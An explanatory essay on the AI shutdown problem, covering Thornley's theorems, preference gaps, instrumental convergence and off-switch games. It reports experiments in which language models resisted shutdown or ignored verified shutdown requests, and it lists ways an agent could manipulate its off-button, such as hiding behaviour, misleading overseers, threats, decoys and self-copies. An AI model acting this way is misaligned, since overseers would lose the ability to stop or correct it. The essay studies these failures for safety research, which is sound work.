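# How agents with preference gaps escape the shutdown theorems

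## The shutdown problem and what it means to lack a preference

The shutdown problem is an open problem in AI safety: how to design an artificial agent that people can always switch off and that does useful work the rest of the time. An agent, in this setting, is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, for instance by browsing the web, running code or sending messages on a user's behalf. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, restated it in terms of a button that sends the agent a signal to shut down. A solution is an agent that meets three conditions:

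1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero poses no shutdown problem, because it has no information about its off-switch and no way to affect it. The problem arises with agents that know people can shut them down and are able to interfere, for example by disabling the switch or copying themselves to another server. Dropping the third condition, that the agent be useful, would make the problem easy, since an agent that does nothing would meet the others. But some developers might then choose to build useful agents that don't meet the other conditions. The agent must also not cause the button to be pressed, because an agent that seeks shutdown is not much help and may misbehave on purpose so that somebody presses it. Thorstad (2026),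 in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this requirement, arguing that there may be nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

An agent that always did what people want would shut down whenever they wanted it to, but nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. Thornley therefore looks for something less demanding, a few simple conditions on an agent's preferences that would keep it from interfering with its shutdown button even if its goals turned out wrong. This target is also narrower than what Soares and colleagues call corrigibility, which includes repairing safety measures and accepting modification. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show how hard the problem is, since agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Thornley proposes avoiding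 this with an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down, and the proposal depends heavily on what "no preference" means.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the reason to expect agents to resist shutdown. An agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it plays no chess while switched off. Staying on is a means to the goal, so the argument doesn't require the machine to fear death, and it applies equally to an agent whose goal is to make money or fetch coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument fails for odd goals such as turning oneself off. Omohundro called these goals perverse and set them aside as irrelevant to most real systems, though some researchers have since proposed giving agents the goal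 of turning themselves off as a safety measure.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model agents that move between states and collect a reward in each, and compare how many of the possible reward functions favour one move over another. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it can never reach another. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown, and only the state it settles in matters. If we assign ten different rewards to these states in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments, and the best policy avoids it in the rest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that it takes a very particular reward function to encourage an agent to shut down. Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems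 concern optimal policies, which learned policies rarely are, and do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

Counting goals is not enough to predict how agents will behave, and some critics object to the argument on these grounds. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and finds that instrumental reasoning still biases it towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. This bias is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent will resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, and that one of them, such as respect for human wishes, could outweigh the advantages of staying on. This is right, but if respect for human wishes reliably wins, somebody has already aligned the agent, or nearly so, and the shutdown problem is about what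 to do if alignment fails.

Language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but the cause is disputed. In a study that Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems, which each model fetched by running a script, and warned them partway through that the next fetch would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to answer later questions in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 2% when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, that the models had two conflicting orders and no clear ranking of them. Once their prompt made the ranking explicit and explained how to comply,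 Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all of 1,000 runs, even when told that a newer model would replace it. They do not rule out a mild preference for survival, and a commenter answered that the argument from goals predicts exactly this protection of a task. Newer models resist too, at rates that depend heavily on the set-up. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to verify the sender. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 47.5% of the time without the verification tool and 11.7% with it. Some agents verified a request and carried on regardless, citing unfinished work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found forbidden shortcuts, including shutdown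 resistance, in 5.1% of low-pressure trials, and the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the honest route to finishing the task was blocked. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put agents under pressure and found self-preservation, defined to include protest and delay, in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents cited their own fate in 37% of those episodes and the task in 30%.

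### Trajectories and lotteries

Thornley frames the problem in terms close to those of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *trajectory* is one possible full sequence of states and actions, and its *trajectory-length* is the number of timesteps before the agent shuts down. For example, an agent that makes five paperclips at the first timestep, makes four at the second, and then shuts down has the trajectory ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, with a trajectory-length of 2.

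An agent rarely knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own, so an agent with mistaken beliefs about its button faces different lotteries from those a well-informed observer would write down. Two lotteries are *same-length lotteries* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, one might give probability 0.6 to trajectories of length 1 and 0.4 to trajectories of length 2, while the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A single trajectory also counts as a lottery, with probability 1 on that trajectory.

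### Indifference and preference gaps

The basic relation between lotteries is weak preference. An agent that weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, ranks X at least as high as Y. Asking the question in both directions gives four possible attitudes:

| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers X to Y |
| no | yes | strictly prefers Y to X |
| yes | yes | indifferent between X and Y |
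| no | no | has a preference gap between X and Y |

"Prefers" on its own means "strictly prefers", so an agent lacks a preference when it is indifferent and also when it has a preference gap (Thornley's term is "preferential gap"). Completeness, a standard axiom of decision theory, rules out gaps.

Changing one of the options can distinguish indifference from a preference gap. A *sweetening* of an option is anything the agent prefers to it, and a *souring* is anything the agent ranks below it. When an agent is indifferent between two options, every sweetening or souring of either one creates a preference. For example, someone indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollars will take whichever one gains a fourth. With a preference gap, the agent still lacks a preference after at least some sweetenings or sourings. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as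 a Solution*, gives the example of choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown. At some pair of salaries, a person lacks a preference between the two careers, and adding a dollar to one salary does not change that.

The fragility of indifference follows from transitivity, the rule that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and let Y⁺ be a sweetening of Y. Then Y⁺ ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, so Y⁺ ≽ X. If X ≽ Y⁺ were also true, then since Y ≽ X, transitivity would give Y ≽ Y⁺, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for Y⁺ over Y. So the agent strictly prefers Y⁺ to X.

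*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an example with three flavours of ice cream. A customer prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but lacks a preference between pistachio and either of them. If the customer were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio. They don't, so they have a preference gap between pistachio and plain mint.

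No single real-valued utility function *u* can represent this customer. Such a function gives each flavour a number, and the customer prefers one flavour to another exactly when its number is higher. The two lacks of preference then require

*u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint) and *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint with chips),

which makes the two mints equal. But the preference for chips requires *u*(mint with chips) > *u*(mint). No choice of numbers satisfies all of this, because equality passes along a chain of options and the customer's lack of preference does not. Thornley blames the representation and sees nothing incoherent in the customer.

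Philosophers call this pattern the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds hints of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where making the legal career slightly better does not settle the choice. Opponents reply that the two careers may have a definite ranking that the chooser does not know, or that "better" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the cases count against Completeness only for someone who already prefers to keep transitivity, since anyone who starts from Completeness can use the same cases to conclude that transitivity fails.

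### Preference as reliable choice

These are mostly disputes about value and about what it is rational to prefer, and an engineer can avoid them by defining preference as a pattern of choice, as Thornley does. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose at random between them. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent feels happier about X, judges X better or represents X as more rewarding.

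The ice-cream case then becomes a record of behaviour. On Monday, the customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday, chocolate chips have arrived, and the customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint with chips. On Wednesday, the pistachio has run out, and the customer reliably takes mint with chips over plain mint. A person or a machine can behave this way, whatever the truth about the value of ice cream. Repeated choices between the same two options, however many, cannot distinguish indifference from a preference gap. To tell them apart, an observer has to improve or worsen one option and see whether the choice is still random.

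This reading defines the terms in a different order. Indifference is a lack of preference that every sweetening and souring turns into a preference, a gap is a lack of preference that remains after some of them, and weak preference means preference or indifference. Thornley acknowledges that this builds the required instances of transitivity into the definitions, so Raleigh's way of running the argument backwards no longer works, because an agent that chooses as the customer does has a gap by definition. On a rival behavioural reading, an agent that lacks a preference keeps whichever option it already has. Thornley rejects this reading partly because some choices have no obvious status quo.

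### Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories

With these terms in place, the condition that Thornley wants to train into agents takes two lines. Its name is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. When two trajectories have the same length, the agent in many cases prefers one to the other.
2. When two trajectories differ in length, the agent never prefers either one.

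Suppose an agent's job is to earn money for its user, and there are only two trajectory-lengths, short and long. Trajectories of each length can earn $1, $2 or $3. The agent prefers the more profitable of any two trajectories of the same length, but it lacks a preference between any short trajectory and any long one. Given two long trajectories, it always chooses the one that earns more. Given a short trajectory that earns $1 and a long one that earns $3, it chooses at random, and it would still do so if the long one earned $1 million.

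Any two trajectories from one column and any trajectory from the other follow the same pattern as the mints and the pistachio. An agent that satisfies POST, a *preference-gap agent*, therefore has many gaps in its preferences. Its gaps are also wider than the customer's. The customer might prefer the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, but no improvement or worsening, however large, gives the agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls the customer's preferences locally incomplete and the agent's globally incomplete. Thornley accepts this difference but sees no reason why gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size.

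POST leaves open which same-length trajectories the agent prefers, so an agent that cares only about paperclips can satisfy it just as well as one that cares about its user's bank balance. Thornley sees this as the main advantage over training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown. What counts as resisting depends on complicated human wishes. For example, an agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. Telling whether two trajectories have the same length only requires counting timesteps.

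## Why caring about the shutdown button leads to manipulating it

An agent could prefer to stay on without acting on that preference, much as a person can prefer sunshine without trying to change the weather. Thornley's First Theorem gives six conditions under which the preference does lead to action. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it.

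### The choice the agent faces

The theorem concerns what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent can do one of three things:

- *Leave*: the agent leaves the button alone and people keep full control of it. The agent's probability that somebody presses it at the next timestep is *g*.
- *Prevent*: the agent tries to stop people pressing it, which lowers the probability to *f*.
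- *Cause*: the agent tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to *h*.

So 0 ≤ *f* < *g* < *h* ≤ 1. These are the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that wrongly believes it can jam the button is in a shutdown-influencing state, while an agent that has never heard of the button is not.

The agent shuts down at once if somebody presses the button, and otherwise carries on. Let Off(Leave) be the lottery the agent expects if it chooses Leave and somebody presses the button, and let On(Leave) be the lottery it expects if it chooses Leave and nobody does. Prevent and Cause have their own On and Off lotteries. Thornley stipulates that the agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or without one, so manipulation takes none of the agent's time or energy. Real manipulation usually takes some, and Thornley has a further theorem for that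 case, which needs stronger premises.

### The six conditions

X ~ Y means that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X to Y. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise.

1. *Option Set Independence.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one set of options, it weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from any set. Adding a third option Z never changes how it ranks the other two.
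2. *Backward Induction.* The agent thinks at least one timestep ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get after each action, and it treats the action as the resulting lottery. Leave, for example, is the lottery *g*·Off(Leave) + (1 − *g*)·On(Leave).
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause in shutdown-influencing states. It may still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button.
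4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If X ~ Y, then moving probability from X to Y makes no difference to the agent. For example, 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z ~ 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
5. *Transitivity.* Weak preference passes along a chain of options, so a strict preference carries across indifference: if X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z, and if X ~ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z.
6. *Better Chances.* For any probabilities *p* > *q*, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y to *q*X + (1 − *q*)Y. In other words, it wants a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

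An agent reliably chooses what it prefers. So if an agent that meets these conditions prefers one of its On lotteries to the matching Off lottery, it will reliably choose Prevent in a shutdown-influencing state. If it prefers one of its Off lotteries to the matching On lottery, it will reliably choose Cause.

### The proof, with an example

The proof first shows that the agent doesn't care which of the three actions led to a given outcome. Off(Prevent), Off(Leave) and Off(Cause) assign the same probabilities to trajectories that differ only in the action taken in the shutdown-influencing state. By condition 3, the agent is indifferent between these matching trajectories. Condition 4 extends this indifference from trajectories to lotteries over them, so the agent is indifferent between all three Off lotteries. By the same reasoning, it is indifferent between all three On lotteries.

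Suppose the agent prefers On(Prevent) to Off(Prevent). Since On(Leave) ~ On(Prevent) and Off(Prevent) ~ Off(Leave), Transitivity gives On(Leave) ≻ Off(Leave). So if the agent has a preference between the two members of one matching pair, it has the same preference in every matching pair.

The last step brings in the probabilities. Because *f* < *g*, Better Chances gives

*f*·Off(Leave) + (1 − *f*)·On(Leave) ≻ *g*·Off(Leave) + (1 − *g*)·On(Leave).

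By Backward Induction, the right-hand side is the action Leave. The left-hand side has the probabilities of Prevent but the outcomes of Leave. The agent is indifferent between those outcomes and the outcomes of Prevent, so by condition 4 it is indifferent between the left-hand side and Prevent. By transitivity, Prevent ≻ Leave. Replacing *g* with *h* yields Prevent ≻ Cause, so the agent chooses Prevent. If the agent instead prefers to be off, the same steps with the preferences reversed show that it chooses Cause. Throughout, the proof relies on Option Set Independence to compare two lotteries without tracking which other options are available.

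Suppose an agent discovers facts for its user and prefers to discover more of them. It has found 5 so far. It will find 10 more if it keeps running and no more if somebody presses the button. Let *f* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.9.

| Action | Chance of ending with 5 facts | Chance of ending with 15 facts | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
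| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6 |

The agent chooses Prevent because it prefers 15 facts to 5 and wants better chances of getting what it prefers. The theorem does not require the agent to maximise an expected number of anything, so the last column is only for orientation. Even if staying on yielded only one extra fact and Prevent lowered the chance of a press only from 0.5 to 0.49, the agent would still choose Prevent, since in this setting it gives up nothing by doing so. An agent whose only goal was to keep its electricity use down would choose Cause.

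The First Theorem covers agents that have a preference between On and Off. Completeness is not one of its six conditions, and the theorem does not show that an agent must have such a preference. Neither half of the theorem applies to an agent with a preference gap between On and Off, and Thornley's later proposal relies on this. The theorem supports a general worry about useful agents only when combined with a separate argument that they will often have such preferences, and that argument uses Completeness.

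### Training the agent to leave the button alone

An agent that has such a preference but still leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the six conditions. Thornley finds most of them hard to give up. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one timestep ahead, and Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. A useful agent might violate Transitivity or condition 4, but it is hard to see how that would keep it from interfering with the button. Violating Option Set Independence is more promising and leads to a different design, utility indifference.

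That leaves Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Backward Induction doesn't force an agent to care only about the effects of its actions, because its lotteries range over whole trajectories, including the agent's past actions. An agent could therefore dislike having tampered with its button, as a person might dislike having lied even when the lie worked. Developers could try to train this dislike by placing the agent in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and rewarding it less when it does. After enough rounds, the agent reliably lets the person through.

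Thornley's first worry is that the resulting aversion may be too narrow. Besides blocking the way to a button, the agent could hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, make threats or promises, get other agents to do the blocking, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Developers could train against each of these methods and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulation or only separate aversions to the methods used in training. The second outcome is a real possibility because manipulation has no simple definition.

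The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose the fact-finding agent maximises expected facts and counts tampering as a loss of 20 facts. In the example above, Prevent gains it only 4 expected facts, so it leaves the button alone. If it can later discover 100 facts by staying on, Prevent gains it 0.4 × 100 = 40 expected facts, which outweighs the aversion, so it tampers with the button. Training would not have revealed this unless it included an opportunity of that size.

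*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a robot that earns a fixed bonus for obeying a command to shut down or stay on, in addition to the value of its task. To ensure obedience, the bonus must exceed the most that the robot could gain by disobeying. When the robot has many tasks, the bonus must grow with their number, and no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient outcomes infinitely good, so the robot could no longer rank them by how well it did the task. The paper avoids both problems with a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

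In this model, however, the human gives the command before the robot moves, so the robot cannot influence which command it gets. The model therefore leaves out hiding bad behaviour and talking people out of a shutdown, which are also the methods that a narrow aversion is likely not to cover. Benavoli and colleagues add that a robot would have trouble learning the ranking from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out the command, the robot learns to prefer whichever option people chose more often, shutdown or continued running, and keeps that preference whatever they tell it. They advise building in the obedience layer and letting the robot learn only the value of its task.

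*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) covers more methods of interference. Nayebi gives the assistant five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task, and weights them so that each safety score outranks the task. The weights can be finite because Nayebi caps the task score. In a one-round game where the assistant can act, shut itself off or wait for the human's decision, the best policy is always to wait, keep the switch working and make only true statements. If the assistant has learned the scores imperfectly, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the error in its scores and planning.

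This answers the worry about strength but much less of the worry about narrowness. The bound in the one-round result assumes that the learned scores are nearly right for every possible history, and Thornley's complaint is that nobody knows how to establish this for situations outside training. Nayebi accepts that data coverage and generalisation are unsolved, and regards them as ordinary machine-learning problems. The truth score also checks each sentence separately, so an assistant could mislead the human using only true sentences without lowering that score.

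### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to shut down. Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but it prefers not to eat it given that its owner has told it to drop it. On Thorstad's reading, the First Theorem describes unconditional preferences, whereas safety depends on what an agent prefers once somebody has asked it to stop.

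To represent this, Thorstad adds a step in which a human may send a shutdown request before the agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause. The request can affect the choice in two ways. First, it can change the agent's beliefs. People rarely demand a shutdown without a reason, so an emphatic demand is evidence that continuing may end in catastrophe, and an agent that cares about the outcome may then prefer to be off. Second, the request becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that respects human wishes could be indifferent between Prevent and Cause when nobody has made a request, yet prefer a trajectory in which it complies with a request to one in which it hears the request and tampers with the button. Such an agent violates condition 3.

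The point about beliefs is compatible with the theorem. A request that turns a preference for On into a preference for Off changes which half of the theorem applies, so the agent now chooses Cause. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem forbids this, but Thorstad's does not. An agent that helps cause a shutdown somebody has just requested seems to do little harm.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the agent still has its unconditional preference before the request arrives, and the theorem applies to it then. An agent that would comply with any shutdown request it received might still prevent one by hiding its mistakes or disabling the channel that carries requests. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires agents not to prevent shutdown requests, so conditional compliance isn't enough, and the agent must also want to hear the request.

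As for the trajectories, an agent whose respect for human wishes was broad and strong enough would escape the theorem, but requiring such respect brings back both of Thornley's worries. Thorstad replies that developers need to train a specific aversion to tampering only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore people who beg them to stop. Showing that agents have this inclination would take a separate argument, since it is much more extreme than failing to do everything people want. The reply is effective against anyone who cites the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but less effective against Thornley, who uses the theorem to find a design whose safety people can be confident of in advance.

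### When an agent wants to hear the request

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, offers a reason for an agent to welcome human intervention, and Thorstad appeals to this line of work. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth 0. Acting at once has expected value E[*U*]. If the human approves the action exactly when *U* is at least 0, deferring has expected value E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never lower than the expected value of acting or switching off, and it is higher than both whenever the robot thinks *U* could turn out either positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

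*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Stuart Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If Rob is instead more confident that the booking is good for Alice, with values from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

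A small doubt about Alice's answer removes this half point. Suppose that with probability ε she gives the wrong answer, because she misspeaks, deceives herself or answers strategically. Asking is then worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, even after a "no" from Alice, Rob calculates that booking has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob would be happy to hear her answer, since information never hurts in this example, but would not agree to be bound by it. Neth points out that deferring and learning are different things, and that the original game hides the difference by making Alice's answer infallible.

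Rob's behaviour now depends on what Rob believed about Alice at the start. Making the robot uncertain was meant to free designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they must now specify good starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that some agents would not value the information either. The standard proof that free information is worth having assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a sophisticated agent should have some doubt that it will update exactly.

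Thorstad asks defenders of the shutdown argument to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Rob is neither, yet ignores Alice's "no" because of a 2% doubt. That example involves only a hotel booking, though, and higher stakes can make deference more robust. Suppose Rob gives a 10% chance to a loss of 1,000 and a 90% chance to a gain of 45. Rob would then override a "no" only if Alice were wrong more than about 71% of the time. But if Rob thinks the chance of the loss is one in 100,000, an error rate of about 0.02% is enough. Thorstad's point about emphatic warnings therefore holds for agents that already take the catastrophe seriously. The agent people would most need to stop is one confident that its plan is safe, and it would attribute the warning to human error.

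An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may also prefer to disable its switch, find out what the human wanted, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this themselves. Benavoli and colleagues show that human indecision can cause problems too, because people who must choose between options they cannot rank will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, and so will look unreliable to a robot that learns from their choices. If the robot also treats its estimate of their preferences as certain, it never does best by deferring. Developers often collect preference data for language models in this way, by making people pick one of two answers.

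Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove human error altogether and still find agents that bypass the switch. Their human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same payoffs as the AI, but each of them knows something that the other does not. In one example, the AI has some code for deleting files from the human's computer. The code is equally likely to suit the old operating system or the new one. Only the AI knows which kind of code it has, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

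| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. The human's best response is then to refuse on the old system, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and to approve on the new one, where it is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human can then infer from the question that the code is new, and approves only on the new system. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, so under the best policy for both of them, the AI bypasses the human half of the time.

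Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the full number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to what the AI already knows, the AI can do as well as possible without ever asking. A request therefore has little effect on the beliefs of an agent that knows more than the people around it, or thinks it does. If instead the AI knows nothing that the human doesn't, it can always defer without lowering the payoff.

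These results assume a single round and free human feedback, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also caution that the payoff may not capture everything people want, so a policy that maximises it by avoiding shutdown can still be bad. Nayebi's assistant, which ranks waiting for the human above its task, would always ask before running the code, giving up the extra 3/4 of a point to leave every decision with the human.

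## How completeness rules out stable neutrality about shutdown

The First Theorem applies to agents that care whether somebody presses their shutdown button. One way around it is to build an agent that finds shutdown exactly as attractive as carrying on, and so doesn't care. If the agent's preferences are complete, this balance is hard to achieve and even harder to maintain, because almost any change in what either outcome offers gives the agent a preference again, and therefore a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

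### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, showed this for agents that maximise expected utility. In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility comes from its ordinary task. If they do, the agent gets a fixed reward *c* for shutting down and less for refusing. Any value of *c* makes the agent shut down after a press. But the size of *c* also affects what the agent does beforehand, when it compares *c* with the utility it could get by carrying on.

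Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, the probability that nobody presses it is *q*, and the task is then worth *V*. The agent can also manipulate people, which lowers the value of the task by *χ* and moves the probability of a press by *δ*. For simplicity, let these numbers be the same whether the agent prevents a press or causes one. The expected utilities are:

- Leave: *qV* + (1 − *q*)*c*
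- Prevent: (*q* + *δ*)(*V* − *χ*) + (1 − *q* − *δ*)*c*
- Cause: (*q* − *δ*)(*V* − *χ*) + (1 − *q* + *δ*)*c*

Subtracting shows that Prevent is better than Leave when *c* < *V* − *χ* − *qχ*/*δ*, and Cause is better than Leave when *c* > *V* − *χ* + *qχ*/*δ*. The agent therefore gives something up to stay on when the reward for shutting down is too low, and to be off when it is too high.

Suppose, for example, that the fact-finding agent has a *V* of 10 facts and a *q* of 0.5. Prevent lowers the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 and Cause raises it to 0.9, so *δ* is 0.4.

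| Cost of manipulation | Agent prevents a press if *c* is below | Agent causes a press if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fact | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 facts | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 facts | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |

Between the two thresholds the agent leaves the button alone, because it would lose more through manipulation than it would gain. That loss gives designers some room for error, in proportion to its size. Soares and colleagues suggest setting *c* equal to the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Here that is 10, which lies between the thresholds in every row.

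Keeping the reward there is the bigger problem, because *V* depends on the agent's prospects. Suppose manipulation means giving up one fact, and the agent finds a better source, so that *V* rises to 15. The agent then prevents a press unless the reward is at least 12.75, so a reward of 10 is too low. If its prospects worsen and *V* falls to 5, it causes a press for any reward above 5.25, so 10 is too high. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts balanced and then wins the lottery. They then examine a correcting term that changes with the agent's prospects, which is the idea behind utility indifference.

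Acting on the incentive identified by the algebra is not always harmful. Soares and colleagues note that an agent might put extra work into making sure that people can shut down a program it has written. This uses some of the agent's resources and may reassure the programmers enough that they are less likely to press the button, so it has the same form as Prevent, but nobody would call it manipulation. The incentive is worrying because it also favours deceiving the programmers or blocking the button.

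This result assumes completeness from the start by using a utility function. The function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be compared, and *V* must be higher than *c*, lower than *c* or equal to it. An agent with no common scale for being on and being off could not subtract the value of one from the value of the other.

A robot with complete preferences can still be obedient. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot whose utility is the sum of two numbers, one for being on or off and one for its task. Suppose the number for being on or off is fixed, whatever people tell the robot. If the task would go equally well either way, the robot obeys a command to shut down only if it values being off more than being on, and it obeys a command to stay on only if the reverse is true. No fixed numbers satisfy both requirements. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by making the value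 of being off depend on the command and ranking obedience above the task. The resulting preferences are complete, but they aren't neutral about shutdown, since the robot always prefers whichever outcome people have commanded.

### The Second Theorem

Thornley's Second Theorem reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. It has only three conditions, Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent that meets them lacks a preference between two lotteries, X and Y. Then:

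1. If the agent prefers some lottery X⁺ to X, it also prefers X⁺ to Y.
2. If the agent prefers X to some lottery X⁻, it also prefers Y to X⁻.
3. If the agent prefers some lottery Y⁺ to Y, it also prefers Y⁺ to X.
4. If the agent prefers Y to some lottery Y⁻, it also prefers X to Y⁻.

In other words, the lack of preference breaks as soon as either lottery gets better or worse, however slight the change.

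An agent that lacks a preference between X and Y is either indifferent between them or has a preference gap. Completeness rules out the gap, so X ~ Y. The four claims then follow from the fragility of indifference, because Transitivity requires the agent to rank X and Y the same way against any third lottery. For example, if X⁺ ≻ X and X ~ Y, then X⁺ ≻ Y. As in the First Theorem, Option Set Independence means that these preferences don't depend on which other options are available.

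The argument needs Completeness only for the step from "lacks a preference" to "is indifferent". Without Completeness, the lack of preference between X and Y may be a gap, and Transitivity then doesn't imply that the agent prefers X⁺ to Y. Transitivity still prevents the agent from preferring Y to X⁺, because it would then have to prefer Y to X as well. But the agent can have no preference between X⁺ and Y, as the ice-cream customer has none between pistachio and mint with chips.

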